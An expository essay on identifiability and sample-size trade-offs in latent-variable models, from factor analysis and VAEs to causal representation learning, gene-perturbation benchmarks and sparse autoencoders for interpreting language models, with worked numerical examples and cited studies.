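The theorem assumes independent latents, a smooth and invertible decoder with no noise, and a fixed, known number of changed factors. It also requires pairs that single out each factor. For example, if one pair has the same size and colour, and another has the same size and position, only size is unchanged in both. Taken literally, this condition excludes pairs that differ in just one of four or more factors, because any two such pairs share at least two unchanged factors. The method worked best when few factors changed, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

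In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so the Ada-GVAE algorithm estimates it with a heuristic. It encodes both images and measures the divergence between the two encoder distributions for each latent. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, it sets a threshold of 1.55, halfway between the smallest and the largest. The first three latents fall below the threshold, so it treats them as shared and replaces each one's two distributions with their average. The rest of the method is an ordinary β-VAE, and β = 1, which adds no extra penalty, usually worked best.

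Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The paired models consistently scored higher on disentanglement. They remained competitive even when the researchers used the true factors to pick the best single-image models. Reconstruction error on the pairs also helped identify which models would do well on later tasks, whereas the earlier study of 12,600 models had found no reliable way to choose a model without labels.

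However, the researchers made the pairs themselves by taking the known factors of one image and redrawing some of them at random. In a real film, factors often change together, as when the arm pushes an object and both move. An older method also performed worse when it was given wrong information about the pairs, namely that only one particular factor had changed when others had changed too.

### Changing one latent at a time

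Biologists can also change a factor themselves. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off or activate a chosen gene, then measure the expression of all genes in individual cells. They repeat this for many target genes and also measure untreated cells. The target gene is a label much like u.

The iVAE would require the latents to be independent given this label, but biological processes affect one another. Causal representation learning allows for this by trying to recover both the latents and the causal links between them. In a simple version, the latents follow

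z = Az + ν

where an entry of A is the direct effect of one latent on another, and the entries of ν are independent. An intervention changes the equation for one latent and leaves the other equations alone.

Suppose that z₂ = z₁ + ν₂, so the first process drives the second, and that z₁ and ν₂ are standard Gaussian variables. Apart from a constant, the log-density of the latents is −½ times

z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²

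An experiment that halves the variance of z₁ turns the first term into 2z₁². The difference from untreated cells is z₁², a single square. An experiment that removes the effect of z₁ on z₂ turns the second term into z₂², and the difference is 2z₁z₂ − z₁², which is not a multiple of any single square. We can therefore tell from the data which process comes first. As in the iVAE, the decoder's stretching cancels out of the comparison. Moran and Aragam trace this strategy to Squires and colleagues, who used it for linear decoders, and to Buchholz and colleagues, who extended it to nonlinear decoders with Gaussian latents.

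Squires and colleagues showed that, even with a linear decoder, recovering the causal links between latents requires at least one intervention on every latent. The results above also require each intervention to cut a latent off from all its causes. Interventions that only weaken those links reveal which latents cause which others, directly or indirectly, but not which links are direct. If the latents do not follow linear equations, some theorems require two interventions per latent.

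A knockout also disables a gene rather than a latent, so if the gene takes part in several processes, the knockout changes several latents at once and these theorems no longer apply.

Interventions offer a new way to interpret a latent. Zhang and colleagues developed a VAE that learns which latent each target gene acts on and applied it to Perturb-seq data. An analyst can describe a latent by the genes whose activation changes it, as well as by the genes that respond to it.

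### Clusters in place of labels

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) proves that latents can be unique without labels, pairs or experiments. The proof assumes that the latents come from a mixture of Gaussians and the decoder is piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces joined at creases. Neural networks have this form if they use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

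The clusters serve the same purpose as u, but nobody needs to observe them or know how many there are. If the decoder is continuous and one-to-one, the latents and the decoder are unique up to a linear transformation and a shift. If the latents are also independent within each cluster, and there are two clusters between which each latent's variance changes by a different ratio, then only the order, scale and shift of the latents remain undetermined.

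The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian mixture's density on any small patch determines its density everywhere. If two models both fit the data and their decoders are both linear on some patch, their latent distributions must match there after a linear transformation, and therefore everywhere.

The latents may not be unique if the decoder is not one-to-one. For example, if the decoder outputs |z|, clusters at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as clusters at −2, 1 and 3.

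An ordinary VAE with a ReLU decoder is the special case of a single cluster, and its decoder is unique up to rotation if it is continuous and one-to-one. This is consistent with the twist example, because the twist is curved and a ReLU network cannot reproduce it exactly. But with enough flat pieces the network can come as close as we like, and the difference in fit could then be too small to detect in any real dataset. I think this seriously weakens the result for practical purposes, since an analyst also needs to rule out decoders that fit almost equally well. Clusters may help by allowing a simpler decoder, as Kivva and colleagues argue, but they leave open how much data is enough.

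They also trained a VAE with clustered latents ten times on handwritten digits. Latents from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.91 after a linear alignment, but only 0.70 without it. The latent space was therefore much the same across runs, but its axes, which an analyst would name, did not fully match.

### Many yes-or-no features

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study binary features, such as right or wrong answers. Their model is

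P(xⱼ = 1 | z) = g(βⱼ + αⱼ · z)

where g is a known S-shaped curve, αⱼ contains the loadings of feature j, and βⱼ is a constant. The latents can have almost any distribution, provided that extreme values are rare enough.

Their first theorem is negative. For almost every set of loadings, an analyst can change the loadings slightly, adjust the distribution of the latents to compensate, and get exactly the same distribution of data. The second theorem limits how large such a change can be. With p features, and after the best rotation, it is at most

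C exp( −c (log p)² )

for some constants C and c. This shrinks faster than any power of p. With many features, a person's answers nearly determine their latents, which leaves little room for a wrong distribution to hide wrong loadings.

In simulations with one latent and only six features, multiplying all the loadings by a common factor could go undetected only if it changed them by at most about one part in 10³⁴. The ambiguity was larger with three latents.

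The theorem covers decoders with a single linear layer followed by a fixed nonlinear function, so it does not apply to deep decoders. It also assumes that the number of latents is known, and it does not determine the rotation, which has to be chosen by a method such as varimax. Some models in use have this form, including the retina model of Biroli and colleagues. If the theorem's conditions hold for that model, the main uncertainty about what its loadings mean comes from the rotation, and the learned distribution of its latents adds little more.

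### From unique latents to useful ones

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data, a model of the right form and the best possible fit. Moran and Aragam list limited data and wrong assumptions among the open problems of causal representation learning. They add that training is sensitive to modelling choices and can have many local optima, so a model whose latents are unique in theory may still produce different latents on different runs.

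Uniqueness does not guarantee meaning either. Moran and Aragam point to principal components, which are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. What counts as meaningful depends on the purpose, so they suggest using labels or other human knowledge to connect latents to concepts. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that even when continuous latents are identifiable, their numerical values have no stable meaning, because the remaining ambiguity allows an analyst to change them. The paper proposes latents with a few discrete states, such as "on" and "off", which are easier to interpret than a value like 1.7 and are unique up to relabelling under its conditions.

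Checking whether a method has found the true latents is difficult even when researchers know them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every common score fails in at least one common setting. For example, the DCI disentanglement score can be perfect when a model has lost nine of ten factors, because it does not penalise missing factors.

*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) tests its method on rendered 3D scenes with known factors. A nonlinear function of the learned latents predicted the two groups of true factors with R² values of 0.959 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But if that function can combine several latents, a twisted set of latents would pass the same test, because the function could undo the twist.

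With real cells, researchers mostly test predictions, since they cannot observe the true latents. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) trained a model, PerturbedVAE, on data from experiments that each changed one gene. The model predicted average expression for 112 pairs of genes changed together, with an average R² of 0.98. This suggests it can combine what it learned from single genes, which would help researchers plan experiments. But genes differ so much in their normal expression that a prediction of no change might also score well. A model with the wrong latents could also predict expression accurately.

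Biologists have had less success interpreting the latents. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) counts only two earlier applications of causal representation learning to Perturb-seq data, and argues that the latents of both are hard to match with known biological processes.

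## Which kind of model needs more data?

With a limited sample, the usual advice is to prefer the linear model because it has fewer parameters to estimate. For 1,000 features and 10 latents, factor analysis has 10,000 loadings, while a decoder with one hidden layer of 128 units has 10 × 128 + 128 × 1,000 = 129,280 weights, excluding biases.

If everyone's latents were known, estimating one feature's loadings in the factor model would be an ordinary regression with 10 coefficients. In the network, the same feature has 128 weights of its own and shares the other 1,280 with all the other features. With 200 observations, a regression with 10 coefficients works well, while one with 128 fits a lot of noise.

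But a linear model that is wrong eventually stops improving as the data grow. In the temperature example, factor analysis fitted to a million days of data would still simulate some days with impossibly low power demand.

### Bias, variance and the crossover

Statisticians call the error that remains with unlimited data bias, and the error from estimating parameters on a limited sample variance. For a model with p parameters, maximum-likelihood estimation on n observations costs roughly p/(2n) units of held-out log-likelihood per observation, provided that n is large enough. Suppose that the network can represent the data exactly, and that the best linear model is 10 units per observation worse. The total losses are then:

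| Observations | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 64.6 |
| 5,000 | 11.0 | 12.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

The network overtakes the linear model at about 6,000 observations. If the linear model's best fit were only 1 unit worse than the network's, the crossover would come at about 60,000. The crossover therefore depends on both the number of weights and how wrong the linear model is, which an analyst rarely knows in advance.

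The formula also overestimates how much data networks need. It assumes that training fits every weight as closely as possible, whereas VAE training penalizes the latents and analysts often stop it early. But the formula leaves out the encoder. An encoder trained on few observations may infer the latents of new ones poorly, which lowers the held-out ELBO even if the decoder is right.

### How fast the error shrinks

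A network of fixed size has a fixed number of parameters, like factor analysis. Theorists often let the network grow with the data instead, so that it can eventually approximate any smooth distribution. This is called nonparametric estimation, and its errors shrink more slowly with added data than those of a model with a fixed number of parameters.

In a correct parametric model, the error is typically proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. For a smooth density over D features, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models*, give the classical rate as

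n^(−β/(D + 2β))

where β measures smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the density has. The error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to any event. With β = 2, the rates imply:

| What the analyst estimates | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| A correct parametric model | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
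| A smooth density over 2 features | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| A smooth density over 10 features | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| A smooth density over 100 features | n^(−1/52) | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |

Nobody could learn an arbitrary smooth density over 100 features, so any method that succeeds must exploit structure in the data. Kwon and colleagues study densities that are products of pieces, each involving at most d features. They prove that a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, can achieve the rate with d in place of D, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the pieces aren't known in advance. If 100 features interact only in pairs, halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times.

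A VAE relies on a different structure, in which all the features depend on a few latents. This could similarly make the number of latents matter more than the number of features, but the theorem does not cover VAEs. Rates also leave out constant factors, so they do not show which method performs better at 500 observations.

*Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders* (Surendran, Godichon-Baggioni and Le Corff, 2025) proves a rate of log n/√n, where n is the number of training steps, not the number of observations. The squared gradient of the ELBO shrinks at this rate, so training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help much, though that point may not be the best one. Running more steps on the same 500 people adds no information about other people. The rate is also the same for linear and deep VAEs, so it cannot show which of them needs more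 data.

### Ten recordings of one walker

Ainsworth and colleagues varied the amount of data for the oi-VAE, which limits the groups of features that each latent can affect. They trained it on 1, 2, 5 or 10 recordings of a person walking, then measured its log-likelihood on a new ordinary walk and on a brisk one. Higher numbers are better:

| Test walk | Model | 1 recording | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
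| Ordinary | VAE, 16 latents | −3,518 | −251 | 18 | 114 |
| Ordinary | oi-VAE, 16 latents | −3,550 | −188 | 31 | 108 |
| Ordinary | oi-VAE, 4 latents | −2,722 | −214 | 27 | 70 |
| Brisk | VAE, 16 latents | −723,795 | −15,413,445 | −19,302,644 | −19,303,072 |
| Brisk | oi-VAE, 16 latents | −198,663 | −6,781,047 | −19,299,964 | −19,302,924 |

Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that the sparsity penalty helps when data are limited. When both models have 16 latents, the oi-VAE does better on the ordinary walk after two and five recordings, but the VAE does slightly better after one and ten. The oi-VAE with four latents has the best result after one recording. There is no four-latent VAE to compare it with, so having fewer latents may explain that result better than sparsity does.

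More surprisingly, all the models get much worse on the brisk walk as the data increase, probably because they learn how little some joints vary in ordinary walking and set the noise for those joints very low. With Gaussian noise, an error of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 50 when the standard deviation is 0.01, but by 5,000 when it is 0.001. A few joints that move differently in a brisk walk could then dominate the total. This would also explain why the models end up within 0.003% of one another after ten recordings. The oi-VAE's advantage with one or two recordings is large in these units, but no model here predicts the brisk walk well.

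The ten recordings contain up to 3,791 frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical and all the frames show the same person. There is one test recording of each kind and no linear model for comparison.

The decoder is also close to linear. According to the appendix, it applies tanh to each input and then takes a weighted sum. If the ordinary VAE applied this decoder directly to its latents, as the description suggests, it was a factor model with only 944 weights for 59 joint angles, in which each latent's effect levels off at extreme values. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much data a deep decoder needs.

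### Direct comparisons at several sample sizes

Few studies fit a linear factor model and a VAE to the same kind of data at several sample sizes. The clearest example comes from the introduction of scVI. Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2017), in *A deep generative model for gene expression profiles from single-cell RNA sequencing*, trained models with ten latents on 720 genes and measured their log-likelihood on held-out brain cells:

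| Model | 4,000 cells | 10,000 cells | 100,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | −1,178.2 | −1,177.3 | −1,169.8 |
| ZINB-WaVE | −1,166.3 | −1,164.4 | – |
| scVI | −1,159.9 | −1,147.8 | −1,128.7 |

scVI gains 31 units between 4,000 and 100,000 cells, and factor analysis gains only 8. This is the pattern one would expect if the linear model has little left to learn. ZINB-WaVE is a linear model with noise suited to counts, like scVI's, so it makes a fairer comparison. At 4,000 cells it accounts for about two-thirds of scVI's lead over factor analysis, which suggests that most of that lead came from the noise distribution. But scVI's lead over ZINB-WaVE grows from 6.4 to 16.6 units by 10,000 cells. ZINB-WaVE ran out of memory at 100,000.

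scVI is already ahead at the smallest size in this table, so the table shows no crossover. Even 4,000 cells provide 2.9 million measurements, about 23 for each of the decoder's roughly 126,000 weights. The cancer study by Rampasek and colleagues, where PCA overtook the VAE at about 20 latents, had only about two measurements per weight. The scVI comparison is limited because the model's creators ran it, used one dataset, and gave the linear models no extra latents. They also scored held-out cells using latents estimated from those same cells, which measures something closer to reconstruction than to the full likelihood.

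Neuroscientists have a similar comparison. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021) tests how well a model predicts the firing of some nerve cells from that of others. The score is the improvement over assuming that each cell fires at its average rate, in bits per spike. Gaussian process factor analysis (GPFA) is a linear factor model whose latents change smoothly over time, and AutoLFADS is a VAE in which a recurrent network generates the latents. These are their scores on four datasets from one experiment, in which a monkey reached through a virtual maze:

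| Dataset | GPFA | AutoLFADS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.187 | 0.346 | 0.159 |
| Large | 0.239 | 0.374 | 0.135 |
| Medium | 0.172 | 0.304 | 0.132 |
| Small | 0.217 | 0.301 | 0.084 |

The full dataset has 1,721 training trials, according to *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026). The VAE's advantage shrinks with less data but does not disappear. On another dataset, with only 462 trials and 65 neurons, the VAE still leads 0.259 to 0.168.

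GPFA is a weak baseline, though. On the full dataset it does worse than smoothing each cell's spikes over time, which scores 0.211. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* notes that more tuning or a version designed for spike counts could improve GPFA's performance. The two models also make different assumptions about how activity changes over time, so the gap between them does not isolate the value of a nonlinear decoder.

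Psychologists often have small samples, but direct comparisons between factor analysis and VAEs are hard to find in their field. The closest comparison is *Robustness of autoencoders for establishing psychometric properties based on small sample sizes*, which compares plain autoencoders with PCA. It also reviews advice on sample sizes for PCA, which varies widely. One rule is to have at least five times as many people as variables, but one study got satisfactory results with fewer people than variables.

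No single sample-size rule could work for every table of loadings. Even if a psychologist knew everyone's verbal ability exactly, estimating a test's loading of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 144 people. A loading of 0.3 would take about 364, because more of the test's variance is noise.

Tuning can matter as much as sample size for a VAE. In simulations of gene expression, *Parameter tuning is a key part of dimensionality reduction* found that the largest of three VAEs got worse at separating cell types as the number of cells increased, and traced this to the training settings. *scBFA* reports that scVI's results depended heavily on the learning rate and the number of training steps. An analyst who uses the same settings at every sample size may therefore mistake the effects of poor training for effects of sample size.

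A small training set can also leave a mismatch between a VAE's prior and the latent values its encoder uses, so that latents drawn from the prior produce poor examples. Chadebec and Allassonnière (2022), in *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders*, instead draw latents from regions the encoder uses, and report that their method's advantage over other VAE methods is greatest when the training set is small. So some of a VAE's apparent need for data can come from how people sample from it.

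### The dispute over predicting gene perturbations

The best-known dispute about simple and deep models in biology concerns experiments that switch genes on or off. Each experiment may measure hundreds of cells, but a model that must predict the effect of a new change can learn only from the changes researchers have tried. A dataset with 110,000 cells can therefore still be small for this purpose if it covers few changes.

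In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep models on cells in which researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The main baseline adds the effects of the two genes. If a gene's log expression is 2.0 in untreated cells, 2.5 when the first gene is activated and 3.0 when the second is, the baseline predicts 3.5 when both are. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. They were also no better at finding pairs with non-additive effects than a baseline that always predicts no change.

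For single genes that were absent from the training data, the comparison used a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Here Y contains the average expression of each gene after each change, and b is the average over all changes. G has ten numbers per measured gene, computed by PCA, and P has ten per changed gene. No deep model consistently beat this linear model, or even b alone. The linear model did best when P came from the same kind of experiment in another cell line, but linear models gained little from what the deep models had learned from millions of untreated cells.

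This is weak evidence about VAEs, because most of the seven are not latent-variable models in the sense used here. Five are foundation models, large networks first trained on general single-cell data. GEARS uses a graph of known relationships between genes. The exception is CPA, an autoencoder that adds a learned vector for each genetic change to a cell's latents. It did especially badly on pairs, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left it out of the test on new single genes because it was not designed for that task. The linear model is closer to factor analysis than most of the seven are to a VAE, since G is a table of loadings and WPᵀ gives each change its latent values.

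*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* replies that the common error measures are at fault. A well-calibrated measure should clearly separate a good prediction from one that contains no information about the particular genetic change. Across 14 datasets, the paper finds that mean squared error and the correlation between predicted and observed differences from untreated cells often fail this test. On better-calibrated measures, deep models beat the mean and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

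An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a change raises 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A model predicts half of each real effect but also adds random errors of 0.1 to every gene. The expected sums of squared errors are:

| Prediction | All 1,000 genes | The 10 genes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40.0 | 0.4 |
| No change | 50.0 | 10.4 |
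| The model | 52.5 | 3.0 |

When scored on all the genes, the model looks worse than useless, although it has found half of the effect. Scoring only the genes that changed reveals the half it found but hides nearly all its false predictions about the other 990. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, raise this objection and list drawbacks for every other measure they consider.

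Mejia, Miller and colleagues, in *Diversity by Design*, give another reason why the mean does well. If all treated cells differ from untreated ones in the same way, for instance because the procedure stresses them, a model can score well by always predicting that difference. *Systema* addresses such shared differences, but it also finds that simple averages perform about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT on ten datasets.

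A benchmark with more latent-variable models gives mixed results. Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *PerturBench*, tested CPA and SAMS-VAE, a VAE in which each genetic change or drug affects only a few latents. They measured the similarity between predicted and observed effects, where 1 is perfect. They also used a rank score, the share of predictions for other changes that come closer to the observed result than the right prediction does. A rank score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell of the table gives similarity, then rank:

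| Model | Pairs of genes, 91,000 cells | Drugs in new cell types, 178,000 cells | Genes in new conditions, 1.6 million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60, 0.035 | 0.16, 0.28 | 0.17, 0.34 |
| CPA | 0.76, 0.007 | 0.38, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| SAMS-VAE | 0.45, 0.021 | 0.44, 0.17 | 0.59, 0.45 |
| Latent additive | 0.79, 0.005 | 0.45, 0.13 | 0.47, 0.38 |

The latent additive model is a simple neural network that represents the change as a vector and adds it to a cell's latents. On the two smaller datasets, CPA beats the linear model on both measures. On the largest dataset, CPA has a much better similarity than the linear model but a worse rank, so it captures what the changes have in common but distinguishes them poorly.

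CPA's good result on pairs may not conflict with its poor result in the other study, because the two studies used different baselines and settings. Wu and colleagues tried at least 60 settings for every model, whereas Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used the defaults. Ahlmann-Eltze's group had asked the models' developers to check its code, and CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse.

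Wu and colleagues also trained the models on three nested subsets of another dataset, each with more cell lines and drug treatments than the last. Most models improved with more data, but CPA's similarity and SAMS-VAE's rank got worse. The simpler latent additive network generally did best on the larger subsets. One might expect the opposite from flexible models, but this result is weak evidence about linearity because the latent additive model is also nonlinear. The extra constraints in CPA and SAMS-VAE are a likelier explanation. Removing SAMS-VAE's sparse mask, along with some of its probabilistic assumptions, raised its similarity from 0.45 to 0.78 on pairs of genes. The mask also makes the model easier to interpret, so the gain in interpretability probably came with worse predictions.

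Later results have not settled the dispute. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reports an average accuracy score of 0.384 for CPA on unseen changes in four cell lines, compared with 0.257 for always predicting the average. For changes unlike any in the training data, the scores fall to 0.117 and 0.073. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a simple method does at least as well as CPA and two models built on VAEs, scGen and scPRAM. In their review of single-cell methods, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models beat linear baselines, and recommend choosing a measure to suit the intended use. For example, a laboratory choosing which genes to test next needs a good ranking, even if the predicted expression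 levels are somewhat off.

### Do disentangled latents save labels?

Even if a model needs many observations, its latents could reduce the number of labels that a classifier later needs. This matters because unlabelled cells or photographs are often cheap to collect, while labelling them requires an expert.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable saving of this kind in their study of 12,600 models. Van Steenkiste and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, tested harder tasks, using puzzles like those in some intelligence tests, in which the solver works out a rule from a grid of pictures and chooses the missing picture. They trained 3,600 reasoning models on the latents of 360 VAEs, and found that more disentangled latents did lead to faster learning from fewer examples. The pictures were artificial, with factors that varied independently.

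Whether disentangling the latents reduces the number of labels needed should depend on the classifier as well as the task. Suppose that a label depends only on verbal ability, which is one of ten latents. A decision tree can find the right rule with a single split. Rotating the latents makes the label depend on a weighted sum of all ten, and the tree then needs many splits and more examples to approximate the rule. But a nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the distances between people, which rotation doesn't change, so it makes the same predictions either way and needs just as many labels.

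Evidence from gene expression is less encouraging for VAE latents in general. *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction* compared PCA, denoising autoencoders and VAEs for learning features to use in a later prediction task. The deep methods did not perform better, whereas Rampasek and colleagues had found a small advantage for a VAE in predicting drug response. Neither study tested whether more disentangled latents need fewer labels.

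## Does the same trade-off arise when researchers read language models?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Anyone who can run the model can collect hundreds of millions of these vectors, so researchers don't need a linear model to compensate for a small sample. The standard method for interpreting these vectors still uses a linear decoder, because its users want to know what the latents mean.

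That method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its data table has one row per token and one column per number in the activation vector x. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form as

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

The second line is the decoder of factor analysis, with W_D as the table of loadings. Each column of W_D is the direction in which one latent moves the activation vector. Training fixes every column's length at 1, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and enlarging the loadings. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token, a rule called TopK.

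Factor analysis has fewer latents than features, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has many more. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for the 2,304 numbers in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with an average of 80 to 320 active per token. With so many latents, countless combinations can reproduce any vector exactly, so the choice among them depends on sparsity. This sparsity limits how many latents are active at once, but each active latent can still change all 2,304 numbers. A sparse decoder instead limits how many numbers each latent can change.

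The rows of W_D have no names like "vocabulary", so researchers cannot read it as a psychologist reads a table of loadings. Instead, they interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. The linear decoder is still useful, because a latent always moves the vector in the same direction, whatever the values of the other latents. Researchers can therefore add or remove a latent's contribution and see how the model's output changes. In the best-known example, researchers increased a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

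### The linear representation hypothesis

An SAE can find the concepts a model uses only if the model stores them as directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. A model can use more directions than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts stored this way can be exponential in the number of neurons.

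*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which some concepts do. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a concept without a direction doesn't show that no concept has one.

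The answer can also depend on how a researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99%. If black and "mine" are 1, and white and "yours" are −1, a piece's colour is the product of "mine or yours" and the colour of the player to move. A weighted sum cannot compute that product, just as it could not represent z₁z₂ in the earlier example.

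### How much survives reconstruction?

Allowing more latents to be active improves an SAE's reconstruction but leaves more latents to interpret for each token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise. But sparsity alone does not make a model readable. They also point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token. Its latents would then be little more than a copy of the data.

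A common test puts the reconstruction back into the language model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. The score, called loss recovered, is

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Suppose that these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10. The score is 97.5%, which sounds excellent, but the typical probability of the right token has fallen by 18%. The score looks good partly because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage.

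SAEs can reconstruct a small model's activations with very little loss. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied them to a transformer that predicts medical diagnoses from a patient's history. With about 15 to 21 active latents per position, the reconstructions explained over 99.7% of the variance and kept about 98% of the model's top predictions. But this is an easy case, because the model has only 2.2 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,133 codes.

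For large language models, variance explained can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models in which a few enormous activations concentrate the variance along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the first principal component. The SAE reproduced that component almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside that component. With 64 active latents, the SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, although they still did better than PCA with 64 components.

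Moving in the same direction makes the latents unstable. Suppose an SAE has to produce the vector (1, 0). It can use one latent with direction (1, 0), or two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 0.83, so that their second coordinates cancel. TopK penalizes neither option as long as both fit within its limit on active latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

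As with rotation in factor analysis, a penalty can select one solution without improving the fit. The latents in the example sum to 1 in the first solution and 1.67 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours the first. Adding such a penalty raised the share of top latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1%. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards. At the same sparsity, the new SAEs did up to 44% less damage to the language model's predictions.

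Better reconstruction also does not always preserve more of the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. A small selection of the network's own neurons, followed by a trained linear correction, reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently did not affect the predictions.

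### Splitting and absorption

As an SAE grows, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. For example, separate latents for jazz and opera might replace a latent for music in general.

Absorption is a less obvious problem that arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose that the model represents a pig by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each concept. An SAE can represent this in two ways:

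| Token | Separate latents | Sum of latents | Absorbed latents | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | mammal = 1 | 1 | mammal = 1 | 1 |
| pig | mammal = 1, pig = 1 | 2 | pig = 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the two tokens exactly, but the absorbed version has a smaller penalty and fewer active latents. Its "mammal" latent represents "mammal except pig", and an analyst who looked only at the examples that activate it most strongly would miss the exception. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%. Thurstone's simple structure had a similar weakness.

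Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and a smaller model, and scored them on eight measures. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction, but absorption got worse in every type. It worsened only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time. At typical levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight measures, although it reconstructed less well than TopK. The usual trade-off therefore appears even among models with linear decoders, since a constraint that makes the latents cleaner also makes the fit somewhat worse.

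### Cutting a curve into pieces

A circle lies in a plane, so an ordinary linear model can reproduce every point on it with two latents. Both would be active for nearly every point, however, and sparsity favours many latents that take turns. If an SAE covers a circle with evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, the unexplained share of the squared length is:

| Latents | Unexplained |
|---|---|
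| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on an artificial circle do reduce their loss by tiling the circle in this way. An analyst would then see 24 latents for one concept. The temperature example had the same problem on a smaller scale, with two factors for one cause.

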